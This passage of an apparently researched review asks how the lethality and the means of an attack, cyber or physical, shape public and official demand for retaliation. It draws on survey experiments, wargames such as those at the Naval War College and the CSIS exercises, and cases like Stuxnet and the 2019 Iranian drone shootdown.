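Kreps and Das found the largest effect of deaths, and Kreps and Schneider found the largest effect of weapons. Both teams asked only about air strikes and described far more deaths than the three-country team did.

The three-country team averaged support for missile strikes and cyber strikes, which could have hidden part of the effect of cyber means. If its respondents moved from physical to cyber responses after a cyberattack, as the cadets did, support for missile strikes might have fallen by 0.4 points while support for cyber strikes rose by 0.1. The average would then have fallen by 0.15 points, which is the difference the researchers found. Separate results for missile strikes and cyber strikes would show whether this happened.

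The experiments also differed in what they told people about the attacker. Kreps and Das named Russia, while the news reports in the three-country experiment described an attack that nobody had yet traced. Leal and Musgrave found that people wanted harsher retaliation against terrorist groups and state agencies than against individuals or civilian hackers. This suggests that having an organized enemy to blame matters more than whether that enemy is a terrorist group or a government. People who didn't know who had derailed the train may therefore have been reluctant to support missile strikes. But fear of war may have reduced support when the attacker was Russia.

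Leal and Musgrave also found that the pressure for harsher responses to severe attacks was especially strong when the attacker was a US citizen, perhaps because punishing a citizen carries no risk of foreign retaliation. But they describe the differences between domestic and international attacks as small overall, so fear of war can't explain most of their results.

#### Who answered, and how carefully

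Most of these researchers used convenience samples of people who were easy to recruit, such as workers on Mechanical Turk. Comparisons between the groups in such a sample are still fair, but the results may not apply to the whole country if deaths or cyber means affect people who take online surveys differently from those who don't. Shandler and colleagues found that the similarity in distress was consistent across countries and across published and unpublished experiments, but the effects on support for retaliation seemed to differ considerably between Americans, Britons and Israelis.

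Careless reading makes real effects look smaller. If a fifth of respondents skipped the sentence describing the weapon, a true gap of 13 points would appear to be about 10. This could help explain why some researchers found no significant effect, but it couldn't produce the large effects that others found.

### Whether cyber means matter more when nobody dies

The three-country experiment and the one by Allison and colleagues both weakly suggested that the use of cyber means affects demand for retaliation more when fewer people die. The SolarWinds poll also suggests this, since the gap in support for retaliation between the hack and an imaginary in-person theft was probably larger than the 13 points that Kreps and Schneider found in scenarios where thousands died. The poll comparison is the least reliable of the three because only one of the thefts was real and the responses included cyberattacks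 as well as physical ones.

If the pattern is real, cyber means matter most in attacks that kill nobody, which are the most common kind. But each piece of evidence is weak. In the three-country experiment, cyber means lowered support by only 0.07 points more after the theft than after the derailment, with a standard error of about 0.12. The confidence interval runs from −0.17 to +0.31, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with one larger than the average effect of deaths in that experiment.

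Interactions are hard to measure because they are differences between differences, so estimates of them include chance error from four groups. If support for air strikes is about 40% to 55% in each group, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction requires a standard error of about 3.6 points (10 divided by 2.8). That takes roughly 770 people per group, or about 3,100 in total. Detecting a 10-point difference between two groups would take only about 770 people in total.

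With 122 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it was about 25 points or larger. Even if Kreps and Schneider had divided their 1,100 respondents among only four scenarios, the interaction would have had to be about 17 points. Halving the size of the interaction a study can detect requires four times as many people. To have the same chance of detecting the 5-point interaction in the earlier invented example about means and effects, a study would need about 3,000 people in each group, or 12,000 in all.

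## Whether officials react as the public does

Most participants in the experiments so far have been ordinary citizens, but officials decide whether a country retaliates. Officials know more about weapons and intelligence than most citizens, and they would have to deal with the other side's response. Scholars disagree about how much these differences matter. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites one study in which elites and non-elites behaved differently and another that argues the gap is overstated.

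Real decisions about retaliation are rare and often classified, so researchers mostly study officials through wargames. The comparison with the public is indirect because researchers haven't reported separate results for officials and ordinary people who faced the same scenario.

### Cyberattacks that players left unanswered

The US Naval War College held six strategic games between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders as players. The players faced an international crisis and could respond with anything from diplomacy to military force. In every game the adversary launched large cyberattacks, some with nuclear effects in allied countries. *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* (Schneider, 2018) reports that none of the American teams responded to these attacks. One player said of cyber that "it's different psychologically." The organizers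 had told players who the attacker was, so doubt about the attacker can't explain the restraint.

Schneider suggests that a country as powerful as the United States may feel able to absorb cyberattacks because it can fall back on its conventional and nuclear strength. Another possibility is that virtual threats don't provoke the gut reaction that physical ones do, in which case officials in other countries would hold back too. Shandler and colleagues found that cyber and conventional attacks distress people about equally, which counts against the second explanation, at least for the public.

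These games were not experiments, because the adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players changed from one game to the next, and Schneider had no comparison group that suffered the same damage from bombs. Most of the teams were also fighting a conventional conflict by the end, so the cyberattacks may have been a minor concern by comparison. The worst effects also fell on allies. Gomez and Winger found that allied deaths didn't significantly raise Americans' support for retaliation, so the games may not show how officials would react to American deaths.

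The players were just as wary of using cyber operations themselves. In five of the six games, they used them only after conventional strikes, and they were more willing to put nuclear systems on alert than to launch a cyberattack. Many feared that hacking the enemy could lead to nuclear war. That fear would explain why they didn't respond to cyberattacks with their own, but not why they didn't choose milder responses.

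In July 2017 the college brought in people from private industry, which owns most American infrastructure. *Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2017) presented about 125 players from industry and government with 66 cyberattacks and studied which ones amounted to a national security incident. The attacks varied in their effects (virtual, physical damage, loss of life or nuclear), in which of 14 sectors they hit, and in whether a state or another group was responsible. Players always knew who the attacker was.

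Attacks on the nuclear industry, and on sectors with strong links to the rest of the economy, such as energy and water, were the most likely to become national security incidents. Attacks that killed people but did little damage outside one sector were less likely to become one, which fits poorly with a threshold at the first death. However, failures that spread through an economy can also kill, so the players may have been reacting to deaths they expected to follow. The researchers also left out combinations that seemed implausible, and only five sectors had a deadly scenario, so it is hard to separate the effect of deaths from that of the sector. People can also call an attack a national security incident without wanting to retaliate for it.

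### Deadly cyberattacks on the United States

Officials may be much less restrained when a cyberattack kills many Americans. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (2025) describes three tabletop exercises that Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri ran for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In each, senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet members and talked through a scenario. At the end, the researchers asked them whether the country was at war.

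| Attacker | Attack and harm | Attribution | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackout, with a few indirect deaths | Private firms disagreed, and US intelligence had reached no judgment | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago, with tens of deaths | US intelligence blamed China with low confidence | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam, with thousands of deaths | US intelligence blamed Iran with high confidence | 8 of 9 |

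In the Iranian scenario, players immediately called for military strikes, and some discussed regime change. In the other two, they looked for a response that would hurt the attacker without starting a world war. The high figure for China is misleading, because China was also blockading Taiwan and had disrupted US military communications. Harding and colleagues didn't think the players regarded any one of these acts as enough for war.

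The deadliest attack also came from the weakest and most clearly identified attacker, so the results fit the effects-based view, the view that doubt about the culprit matters most, and a simple fear of nuclear powers. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and want to run 30 to 40 more games that vary these features separately and include attacks without casualties.

When the players discussed the Russian scenario, the one acting as treasury secretary argued that only violence would persuade Americans to accept a world war, and dismissed the deaths in the blackout as indirect. Others replied that people had still died, and that a blockade can be an act of war without killing anyone. Harding and colleagues assume that officials would clearly have seen an act of war if a foreign bomb had killed a dozen people in Chicago. They may be right, but they didn't run that scenario.

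When the researchers asked about the attacker's intent, most players said it didn't matter, though at least one hesitated to call the poisoning in Chicago an act of war because China might only have wanted to make people sick. This weakens the possible explanation that the public is restrained after a lethal hack because people suspect the hackers didn't mean to kill, but officials and the public may differ on this.

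The players disagreed about whether the public would need to see sharp retaliation. One wanted a physical response that people could see, because nobody would know about a cyber or covert one. If many officials think like this player, they may overestimate public support for force, since Americans in Kreps and Das's survey were far more willing to support sanctions than air strikes after a cyberattack.

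### A drone and a crewed aircraft

None of these researchers compared a cyberattack with a physical attack, or a deadly attack with an otherwise identical one that killed nobody. Lin-Greenberg made the second comparison, using games that provide the closest evidence on how officials would react to a physical attack that destroys property without hurting anyone.

Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at a US air operations center and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond to an incident. In the scenario, a US ally called Dakastan had a territorial dispute with its neighbor, Katunia. Both countries were fictional so that participants could speak without revealing classified information. Katunian forces shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane in Dakastan's airspace,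 and the wreckage fell in Katunia.

Four teams read that the plane was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose four crew members all died. The scenarios were otherwise identical. Teams could recommend whatever they liked, and note-takers recorded their discussions.

| | Drone (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
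| Wanted to weaken Katunia's military | 0 | 3 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The first drone team moved later flights farther from the border and recommended a public condemnation. The second proposed going to the United Nations, threatened sanctions, and planned to send fighter jets with future drones. The third recommended a formal protest, a higher alert level, and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth recommended a show of force near the disputed region.

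All three teams that lost a crew recommended limited strikes. One chose a single missile site, which an American aircraft could hit without leaving friendly airspace. Another chose military hangars, to weaken Katunia without killing many people. The third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group is 1 in 35. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if half of all such teams would recommend strikes over a drone, all four drone teams would decline about one time in sixteen.

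#### The players' reasons

The teams that lost a drone joked about it. One player asked where to bury the survivors, and another suggested sending Katunia a bill. They called the Predator "mostly disposable" and agreed not to go to war over one. But they didn't want to ignore the attack, because Katunia might shoot at a crewed plane next. They decided to show that the United States was able to strike, but not to carry out a strike.

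The teams that lost a crew spoke with more emotion. "The gloves are off," said an Army colonel, and a Marine called recovering the bodies "everything we stand for." They didn't mention the cost of the plane, so the difference in price between an MC-12 ($17 million) and a Predator (just over $4 million) is unlikely to explain the results.

Lin-Greenberg had expected both anger and calculation to matter, and found some evidence of anger, but most of the discussion was about preventing further attacks and preserving America's reputation. The deaths seem to have affected the players' calculations as well as their emotions. One player argued that the United States had to impose a heavier penalty for shooting down Americans, a goal that doesn't depend on a desire for revenge. This is consistent with the three-country experiment, which found that anger explains only part of the effect of deaths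 on public demand for retaliation.

#### Danger without death

A survey of 158 US military officers suggests that deaths are only part of the explanation. Lin-Greenberg described a similar attack and varied whether the aircraft was a drone or had a pilot. In the versions with a pilot, the pilot died, was captured, or was rescued and returned home safely. Each officer chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site that had fired.

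On average, officers wanted a harsher response when the aircraft had a pilot, even if the pilot survived. Capture is a serious harm in itself, but when the pilot was rescued, some officers seem to have reacted to the danger or to the attacker's willingness to kill. If people react the same way to attacks on other targets, they might demand more retaliation for blowing up a staffed building than an empty one, even if everyone got out.

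#### How much a drone resembles other property

A Predator is a military drone that commanders expect to lose occasionally, and the players were better able than most people to see it that way. An attack on a power station at home would disrupt civilian life and might seem much more threatening. Lin-Greenberg also expects officials to lose patience if a rival keeps shooting down their drones, especially if their country has few of them.

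The games nevertheless count against the idea that physical force automatically produces demand for physical force in return. A missile destroyed an American drone in plain view, and no team wanted to respond with a missile. Every version of the attack was physical, so the games can't show whether the players' response would have been even milder if hackers had crashed the drone.

Russia followed a similar pattern in 2015. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone that October, Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), instead describe the second response as a mix of cyberattacks and economic threats without military force. Both accounts can be right if Russia used force against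 Turkey's partners but not against Turkey. The United States also held back from air strikes after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019.

### Threats that players didn't make

Restraint can encourage attacks if attackers come to expect it. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they thought retaliation was unlikely. A country can try to prevent this by threatening retaliation in advance, but it is hard to tell whether such threats work, because if no attack follows, it may be that nobody was planning one.

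*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a game called Tantalus that avoids this problem. Each player chooses an action, such as a cyberattack or a conventional attack, and then receives the other players' threats. Players whose plans the threats affect may change them before the game carries them out, so the researchers can count the attacks that players planned and then abandoned. They collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players.

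Players planning a cyberattack were as likely to back down after a threat as players planning a conventional attack. But players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyberattack. Booth and Reddie think these players had resigned themselves to being hacked, and conclude that threats work against cyberattacks but governments are neglecting them.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a threat stops 40% of planned attacks of either kind, and that players threaten retaliation against half of conventional attacks but only a tenth of cyberattacks. Threats would then prevent 20 of every 100 planned conventional attacks and 4 of every 100 planned cyberattacks.

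More threats would not necessarily work equally well, though. Players chose when to make threats, and the few who made them over a cyberattack may have picked the cases where the attacker was most likely to back down. Randomly assigning threats would settle this. The attackers in Tantalus also seem to have taken threats over hacking seriously, but real governments might not after seeing years of cyberattacks go without a military response.

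Tantalus provides some of the best evidence that people playing the role of a government treat cyberattacks differently from conventional ones, because both kinds of attack appeared in the same game and hundreds of groups played it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the means of attack. Players may have made fewer threats because they expected less damage, and Booth and Reddie note that cyber operations are generally less destructive than conventional attacks.

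### Crises between nuclear powers

Neither the public nor wargame players were eager to escalate in fictional crises between nuclear-armed states. Jensen and Valeriano's Atlantic Council study, which they call a simulation, surveyed about 3,000 members of the public in the United States, Russia and Israel through the polling company YouGov in December 2018 and January 2019. Respondents advised a fictional country, Green, in a dispute with its rival, Purple. Half read that the crisis had begun with a cyber incident, and half could choose cyber operations as a response.

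Only 9.9% of Americans, 15.8% of Russians and 5.5% of Israelis wanted to escalate. Within each country, the share varied by less than 3 percentage points across the four versions of the scenario. Demand for escalation was therefore about the same whether or not the crisis began with a cyber incident, though the scenarios weren't designed to hold the amount of harm constant.

Jensen and Valeriano go further and argue that cyber operations offer governments a way out of a crisis. They point out that Russians with cyber options were more likely than expected to favor de-escalation. In their figures, 53% favored it, compared with 49% of Russians without cyber options, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*, adds that participants chose whether to escalate before they saw their options. If so, the options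 couldn't have influenced that choice.

Having cyber options seems to have changed what Americans did next. Without them, 110 Americans chose a show of military force, compared with 66 in the equally large group that had them. Part of this drop comes from having more options to choose from, since the number who chose targeted sanctions also fell, from 125 to 88. As Fischerkeller points out, the researchers decided in advance which responses counted as de-escalation. The study also had no opponent who could react, so it can't show whether a cyber operation would calm a crisis or make it worse.

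#### Fear of a cyberattack on nuclear forces

The 580 players in the game by Schneider and colleagues included students, academics, military officers and business people. About 27% had government experience, and 71% were American. The players formed 115 teams, each of which played the cabinet of a country whose nuclear-armed neighbor had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbor invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

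The researchers randomly assigned some teams an exploit, a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system that would probably stop the enemy from launching. They also randomly assigned some teams a vulnerability, meaning the enemy could do the same to them.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
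| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Among players with only a vulnerability, 60% said in the first scenario that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so in the second. Many experts had predicted the opposite, that a country would strike first if it feared losing control of its weapons to hackers. Similarly, some of Kreps and Schneider's survey respondents did not want to retaliate for a cyberattack because they feared being hacked again.

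All the teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit for hacking the enemy, which is probably not a coincidence. The difference in nuclear alerts between groups is less reliable, because each group had only about 29 teams and gaps of 10 to 13 points could easily arise by chance. Players seem to have had great faith in hacking, since more than 30% of the teams without an exploit in the second scenario included one in their plans anyway.

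This enthusiasm contrasts with the Naval War College games of 2011 to 2016, in which players thought cyberattacks were highly escalatory and mostly avoided them. Many of the later players described the exploit as the less escalatory option, partly because it was covert. Attitudes may have changed, but the games were also designed differently. The later teams played a fictional country, and the researchers gave them a cyber weapon that was described on a slide as having a high probability of success.

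One team's plan suggests that a cyberattack may not have to kill anyone to bring severe retaliation. The plan authorized lower-level commanders to launch nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the country's nuclear command system, even if the enemy had used no nuclear weapons. Such an attack might hurt nobody, but it would threaten the country's ability to defend itself. Other teams considered automating their nuclear response. However, these were plans for an attack that hadn't happened yet, and the researchers didn't test how teams would respond after one.

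### What the games leave out

If each team counts as one observation, Lin-Greenberg's 28 players provide only seven, and the roughly 30 players in the 2025 exercises provide three. In the only Naval War College game where players used cyberattacks early, the leader of the American team had an extremely aggressive strategy. But teams can also restrain individuals. A player in the game by Schneider and colleagues reported being removed by teammates as head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

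Few of the players would make the final decision in a real crisis. Lin-Greenberg notes that elected leaders may care more about public opinion than military officers do, though officers' advice shapes leaders' options. The West Point cadets, who answered cyberattacks with force more often than the Naval War College teams did, were even further from making such decisions. Most of the evidence comes from Americans, who may feel unusually able to absorb an attack or exposed to the next hack.

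Lin-Greenberg warns that the low stakes of a war game may make players bolder than they would be in a real crisis. If so, their restraint after the loss of a drone is more convincing, but their strikes after the loss of a crew may exaggerate what officers would really recommend. Players also don't see grieving families on television or hear from angry voters, so a game may understate the pressure to retaliate after people die. Nobody knows which error is larger. Comparing two versions of a game is safer than relying on either alone if the errors are about equal in both, but that is doubtful when only one version has deaths.

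Researchers also can't check the games about nuclear powers against a real case. Fischerkeller observed in 2021 that two nuclear-armed peers had never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. Valeriano, Jensen and a coauthor had found that cyber operations between rivals from 2000 to 2014 didn't lead to crises or wars, but Fischerkeller argues that none of the disputes they studied was itself a crisis. One researcher found that even among disputes involving military threats or force, only 23% included a crisis, in which leaders see a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a heightened chance of fighting. Officials who ignore a hack in ordinary times might see the same hack during a crisis as the start of a war.

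## Whether public demand changes what governments do

Public demand for retaliation can push a government toward force only if people learn of the attack, want to punish the attacker and would turn against a leader who held back. The leader must also expect this reaction and worry about it more than the risks of retaliating.

Each condition reduces the pressure on a government to retaliate. Suppose that 80% of voters hear about an attack, 40% of those want air strikes, and a quarter of those would turn against a president who refused. Then 32% of all voters would want air strikes, but only 8% would turn against the president for refusing. If more than 8% would turn against the president for ordering the strikes, refusing would lose the president less support. Most surveys on retaliation measure only what people want.

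### The price of an empty threat

Political scientists have researched how voters punish leaders mainly by studying audience costs, the domestic support a leader loses by making a threat and then failing to carry it out. Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises because leaders who expect to lose a lot of support by backing down avoid making empty threats, so the cases where they would lose the most rarely happen.

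Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments in public opinion surveys. In the basic scenario, a country invades its neighbor and the United States doesn't intervene. Some respondents read that the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out, while others read that the president had threatened to use force and then done nothing. The invasion is the same in both versions, so any difference in approval comes from the broken threat. Tomz found this loss of approval, known as an audience cost, under a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the president escalated further before backing down.

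Party loyalty doesn't necessarily protect a leader from audience costs. In an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump (*An Experiment on Political Polarization and Audience Costs*).

But a president who backs down avoids a war, which may also be unpopular. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager points out that Tomz didn't compare audience costs with the political damage from fighting. Trager reports two large experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. The invented figures below show why the comparison matters.

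| What the president does after an attack (invented figures) | Approval |
|---|---|
| Makes no threat and does nothing | 55% |
| Threatens air strikes and does nothing | 40% |
| Threatens air strikes and carries them out | 45% |
| Threatens air strikes and launches a minor cyber operation | 52% |

The audience cost here is 15 points, the difference between the first two rows. After making the threat, the president gains 5 points by bombing instead of backing down. But if the strikes would leave approval at 35%, backing down would be the better choice politically, even though the audience cost would still be 15 points. A president who had never made a threat would be most popular doing nothing.

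This last case may be the most relevant to a surprise attack that kills nobody, since the victim's leader may not have threatened anything specific. Audience costs measure the political damage from breaking a promise about such an attack, rather than from ignoring the attack itself.

Even that penalty depends on how researchers describe the situation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post by researchers on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes an experiment that told some respondents whether Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When people thought it would succeed, they approved less of a president who had stayed out from the start, so the penalty for backing down was smaller by comparison. Some of what looks like anger over a broken promise may therefore be a judgment that the president handled the crisis badly.

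Historical crises support the theory less than surveys do. Leaders seldom make clear commitments, and people care about their country's honor largely regardless of whether anyone has made an explicit threat.

Leaders may also have reasons to use force when few voters ask for it. Friedman (2022) argues in *How Leaders Use Foreign Policy Positions to Shape their Personal Images* that presidents and candidates can take positions more hawkish than voters want to look strong, and supports this with a survey experiment and archival evidence. A president might gain by bombing a country after an attack that caused no casualties if voters admired the resolve this showed, even though they disliked the bombing. Low demand for retaliation in a survey therefore doesn't guarantee that leaders face little political pressure to retaliate.

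### Satisfying voters with a cyber operation

A leader who has threatened force might be able to fulfill the threat with a limited cyberattack. *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (Shandler, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which people judged a president's leadership after the use of either cyber or conventional force. They accepted cyberattacks as forceful enough to fulfill the threat, even when the attacks were brief and achieved nothing important. Shandler concludes that such operations satisfy the public's desire for military action and let leaders de-escalate without being punished at home.

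This makes public demand a weaker cause of war than it appears in polls. If 50% of people want a "military response" and a token hack would satisfy most of them, the president can meet that demand without bombing anyone. A survey that offers only air strikes or inaction may also exaggerate the pressure for air strikes.

This finding is in some tension with the means-based view, which holds that people treat an enemy's cyberattack as less serious than a bombing. For both to be true, voters would have to consider a hack forceful when their own side carries it out and mild when the enemy does. That is possible, because a reply may only need to show that the government did something. People may also regard both hacks as forceful but think their own side's hack is the right response to the enemy's.

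An operation can't satisfy voters who never hear about it, though. Respondents in the experiment knew about the cyberattack because the researcher told them. Governments often keep real cyberattacks secret to protect their methods or to avoid publicly humiliating the other side. A leader who wants to satisfy voters has to give up some of that secrecy, perhaps by leaking the story.

#### How much Americans like cyber weapons

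Allison and colleagues found that Americans preferred cyber weapons to other options, but on average respondents neither approved nor disapproved of either cyber or conventional strikes.

Polls about retaliation show a clearer preference. Leffel, in *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats, but Are Divided on Best Response*, reports a July 2021 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs about how to respond to cyberattacks:

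| Response to a cyberattack | Support |
|---|---|
| Sanctions | 85% |
| Cyberattacks on the other government's computers | 59% |
| Air strikes on the other country's military | 41% |
| Cyberattacks on the other country's civilian infrastructure | 35% |

More people supported air strikes on soldiers than cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, so the target can matter more than the weapon. Support for air strikes was more than three times as high as in Smeltz and Helm's poll about SolarWinds six months earlier. The July question didn't name Russia or describe a particular hack, so people could imagine a weaker enemy or a worse attack.

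Americans were much less sure about hacking when the enemy was Russia and the United States had not been attacked. In a YouGov poll from spring 2022, also reported by Leffel, 38% called cyberattacks on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine a good idea, 33% called them a bad idea and 29% didn't know. Sending weapons to Ukraine had 62% support. People evidently saw hacking Russia as a serious step, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they always regard cyber operations as a safe option.

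The public's preference for cyber strikes also seems to disappear after a lethal cyberattack. Shandler, Gross and Canetti (2021), in *A fragile public preference for cyber strikes*, ran two experiments with 2,585 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. The high support for cyber strikes vanished among people who had watched news reports of a lethal cyberattack. The second experiment suggested that this happened because destructive hacks made people less likely to think of cyber weapons as less lethal than other weapons.

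These respondents probably came from the three-country experiment and its follow-up, because the totals match exactly. The result is therefore better read as another finding from those experiments than as independent confirmation.

If it holds, a cyber reply would do the most to satisfy the public after an attack without casualties and the least after a lethal one, when demand for retaliation is higher. After a deadly hack, a president facing an angry public might find that hacking back no longer seemed like the restrained choice, or no longer seemed sufficient.

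### Whether politicians and officers listen

Some experiments have tested directly whether public opinion changes the views of people in power. Allison and colleagues cite a study by Chu and Recchia in which seeing public opinion data changed British parliamentarians' views on international issues. They also cite work by Lin-Greenberg showing that public resistance makes military officers more wary of recommending force, and a study by Smetana and coauthors in which public preferences affected policymakers' willingness to support using nuclear weapons.

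The finding that public opposition holds officers back doesn't imply that public anger would push them toward a strike they thought unwise. An officer who thinks a strike is a bad idea can accept public opposition as another reason against it, but has to overcome a professional judgment to accept public demand as a reason for it. The evidence that public opinion restrains governments is therefore stronger than the evidence that it drives them to retaliate.

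### Four attacks that killed nobody

Real cases show what governments did, though not always why. None of the four attacks below killed anyone.

| Attack | Harm | Publicity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Malware destroyed about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges | Neither the United States nor Israel admitted it; Iran played down the damage | No equivalent retaliation; Iran built up its own hacking forces |
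| Natanz, April 2021 | Sabotage cut power to an enrichment plant and damaged centrifuges | Iran announced it and blamed Israel | Iran began enriching uranium to 60% |
| US drone, June 2019 | An Iranian missile destroyed an unmanned surveillance aircraft | Both governments announced it at once | Trump canceled air strikes; the United States carried out a cyber operation |
| Albania, July 2022 | Hackers disrupted government websites and online services | Albania publicly blamed Iran in September | Albania cut diplomatic ties and expelled Iran's diplomats |

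The two attacks on Iran's nuclear program come closest to holding the target and the victim constant. American Security Project's *Attacking the Grid* notes that Stuxnet met no equivalent retaliation. But Iran did respond over time. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, write that Iran's hackers focused almost entirely on dissidents before Stuxnet. Afterward, they write, the country raced to develop its hacking abilities and attacked American banks. Historians can't easily tell which of those later operations were revenge.

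Few Iranians could have demanded a quick response to Stuxnet, because for a long time even the plant's engineers didn't know why centrifuges were failing. After the 2021 sabotage at Natanz, Iran's leaders publicized the attack themselves and promised revenge, but their main response was to advance the nuclear program, including by enriching uranium to 60%. This suggests that publicity creates pressure to respond visibly but doesn't determine how. Enriching to 60% also strengthened Iran's position in the Vienna talks on reviving the nuclear deal, so its leaders had good reason to do it even without public anger.

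Early reports disagreed about whether the saboteurs at Natanz had used a cyberattack or explosives. If they used explosives, as many later reports held, then Iran responded without open force to a physical attack that caused no casualties. Its response may not have been entirely peaceful, though. Two days after the sabotage, someone attacked an Israeli-owned cargo ship off the United Arab Emirates. Israeli officials blamed Iran, but the two countries had already been attacking each other's shipping for some time.

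Albania's decision to cut diplomatic relations with Iran was a severe response to a cyberattack, and it was close to the most that a country of fewer than three million people could do alone. Albania belongs to NATO, but much larger members would have had to agree to treat disrupted websites as an armed attack, and they had no wish to fight over them. The case shows that a cyberattack without casualties can end diplomatic relations, but it is weak evidence of what Albania would have done with an air force able to reach Tehran.

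#### The drone and the canceled air strike

The downing of the American drone is the most informative of the four cases because Trump gave a reason for holding back and pollsters asked Americans what they wanted. Trump wrote that the military had been "cocked and loaded" to hit three sites when he asked how many people would die. A general told him 150, and he stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due. Fortune (2019) reported that he later said of the plan, "I didn't think it was proportionate."

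On this account, the deaths that mattered were those that retaliation would cause. Most experiments vary how many people the attacker killed but leave respondents to guess how many the proposed air strikes would kill. A person who weighs the two death tolls against each other might support bombing a radar station over a lost drone if the station were empty but oppose it if the station were staffed.

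This may not have been the whole explanation. Baldor and Riechmann (2019), in *Trump calls off Iranian strikes, citing likely deaths*, asked how a president could have learned of likely casualties only minutes before an operation. The Algemeiner's *Trump Says He Aborted Retaliatory Strike to Spare Iranian Lives* carried a Reuters report that Trump had sent Tehran a message through Oman, warning of an imminent attack but saying that he opposed war and wanted talks. If he wanted talks, he had a reason to cancel the strike regardless of public opinion.

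The case is also evidence against a simple rule that governments don't use force when nobody has died. Trump came close to bombing Iran over the loss of an unmanned aircraft, whereas none of the teams that lost a drone in Lin-Greenberg's games recommended a strike.

Polls from that summer differed widely on what Americans wanted. Ipsos' *American Opinion on Military Intervention in Iran* describes a survey in May, before Iran shot down the drone. Austin County News Online summarized a YouGov poll also taken before the shootdown, but after attacks on two oil tankers near the Strait of Hormuz. The Hill polled registered voters on June 22 and 23, just after Trump canceled the strikes.

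| Situation | Supported military action |
|---|---|
| Iran attacks US military forces first (hypothetical, Ipsos) | 79% |
| Attacks on two tankers, if Iran was responsible (YouGov) | 47% |
| Iran shoots down a US drone (The Hill) | 24% |

Half of the 79% wanted only air strikes, and the other half also wanted a ground invasion. The drone belonged to US military forces, so the hypothetical attack in the Ipsos question had now literally happened. Yet only 19% of voters in The Hill's poll wanted a limited strike and 5% wanted a declaration of war, while 58% preferred a nonmilitary response. This is most likely because people who read about an attack on "forces" pictured dead soldiers, as respondents in the three-country experiment did when they weren't given details.

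The wording probably explains part of the difference too. YouGov asked whether people would support or oppose military action, while The Hill asked which outcome they most wanted, and 49% chose a negotiated end to the hostilities. Someone who preferred negotiations could still have supported a strike if Trump had ordered one. Trump's decision may also have influenced the answers, since voters who trusted him had just heard him call the strike disproportionate. The 24% is therefore a better measure of opinion after the decision than of the pressure he faced before it.

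Opposition to war with Iran lasted into July. In a Gallup poll that month, cited by the US Institute of Peace, 78% of Americans preferred economic or diplomatic efforts to military action, but only 53% still wanted to refrain from force if those efforts failed.

#### The cyber operation on the same night

Trump let a cyber operation go ahead on the night he canceled the air strikes. Officials told reporters that it knocked out a database Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to target oil tankers and other shipping (Iran Times, 2019).

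The operation is unlikely to explain voters' low demand for military action, because many of them hadn't heard about it. Reporters had the story within two days, probably because officials wanted it known, but The Hill was already conducting its poll by then. The US government had still not publicly acknowledged the operation months later. The case seems to fit Shandler's theory well, in that a leader who had talked about force used a cyberattack, but the operation may have done less to satisfy voters than officials, who could tell themselves and Iran that the United States had responded.

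### Casualty-free attacks that brought force

In May 2019 Israel's air force destroyed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas's hackers were using. Healey and Jervis call this the main publicly known example of a physical response to cyberattacks, but they add that Hamas isn't a state and that the building was empty because Israel had given a warning. Israel said it had blocked the cyberattack before striking. It was also already bombing Gaza that weekend in response to rocket fire, so hitting one more target didn't cross a new threshold.

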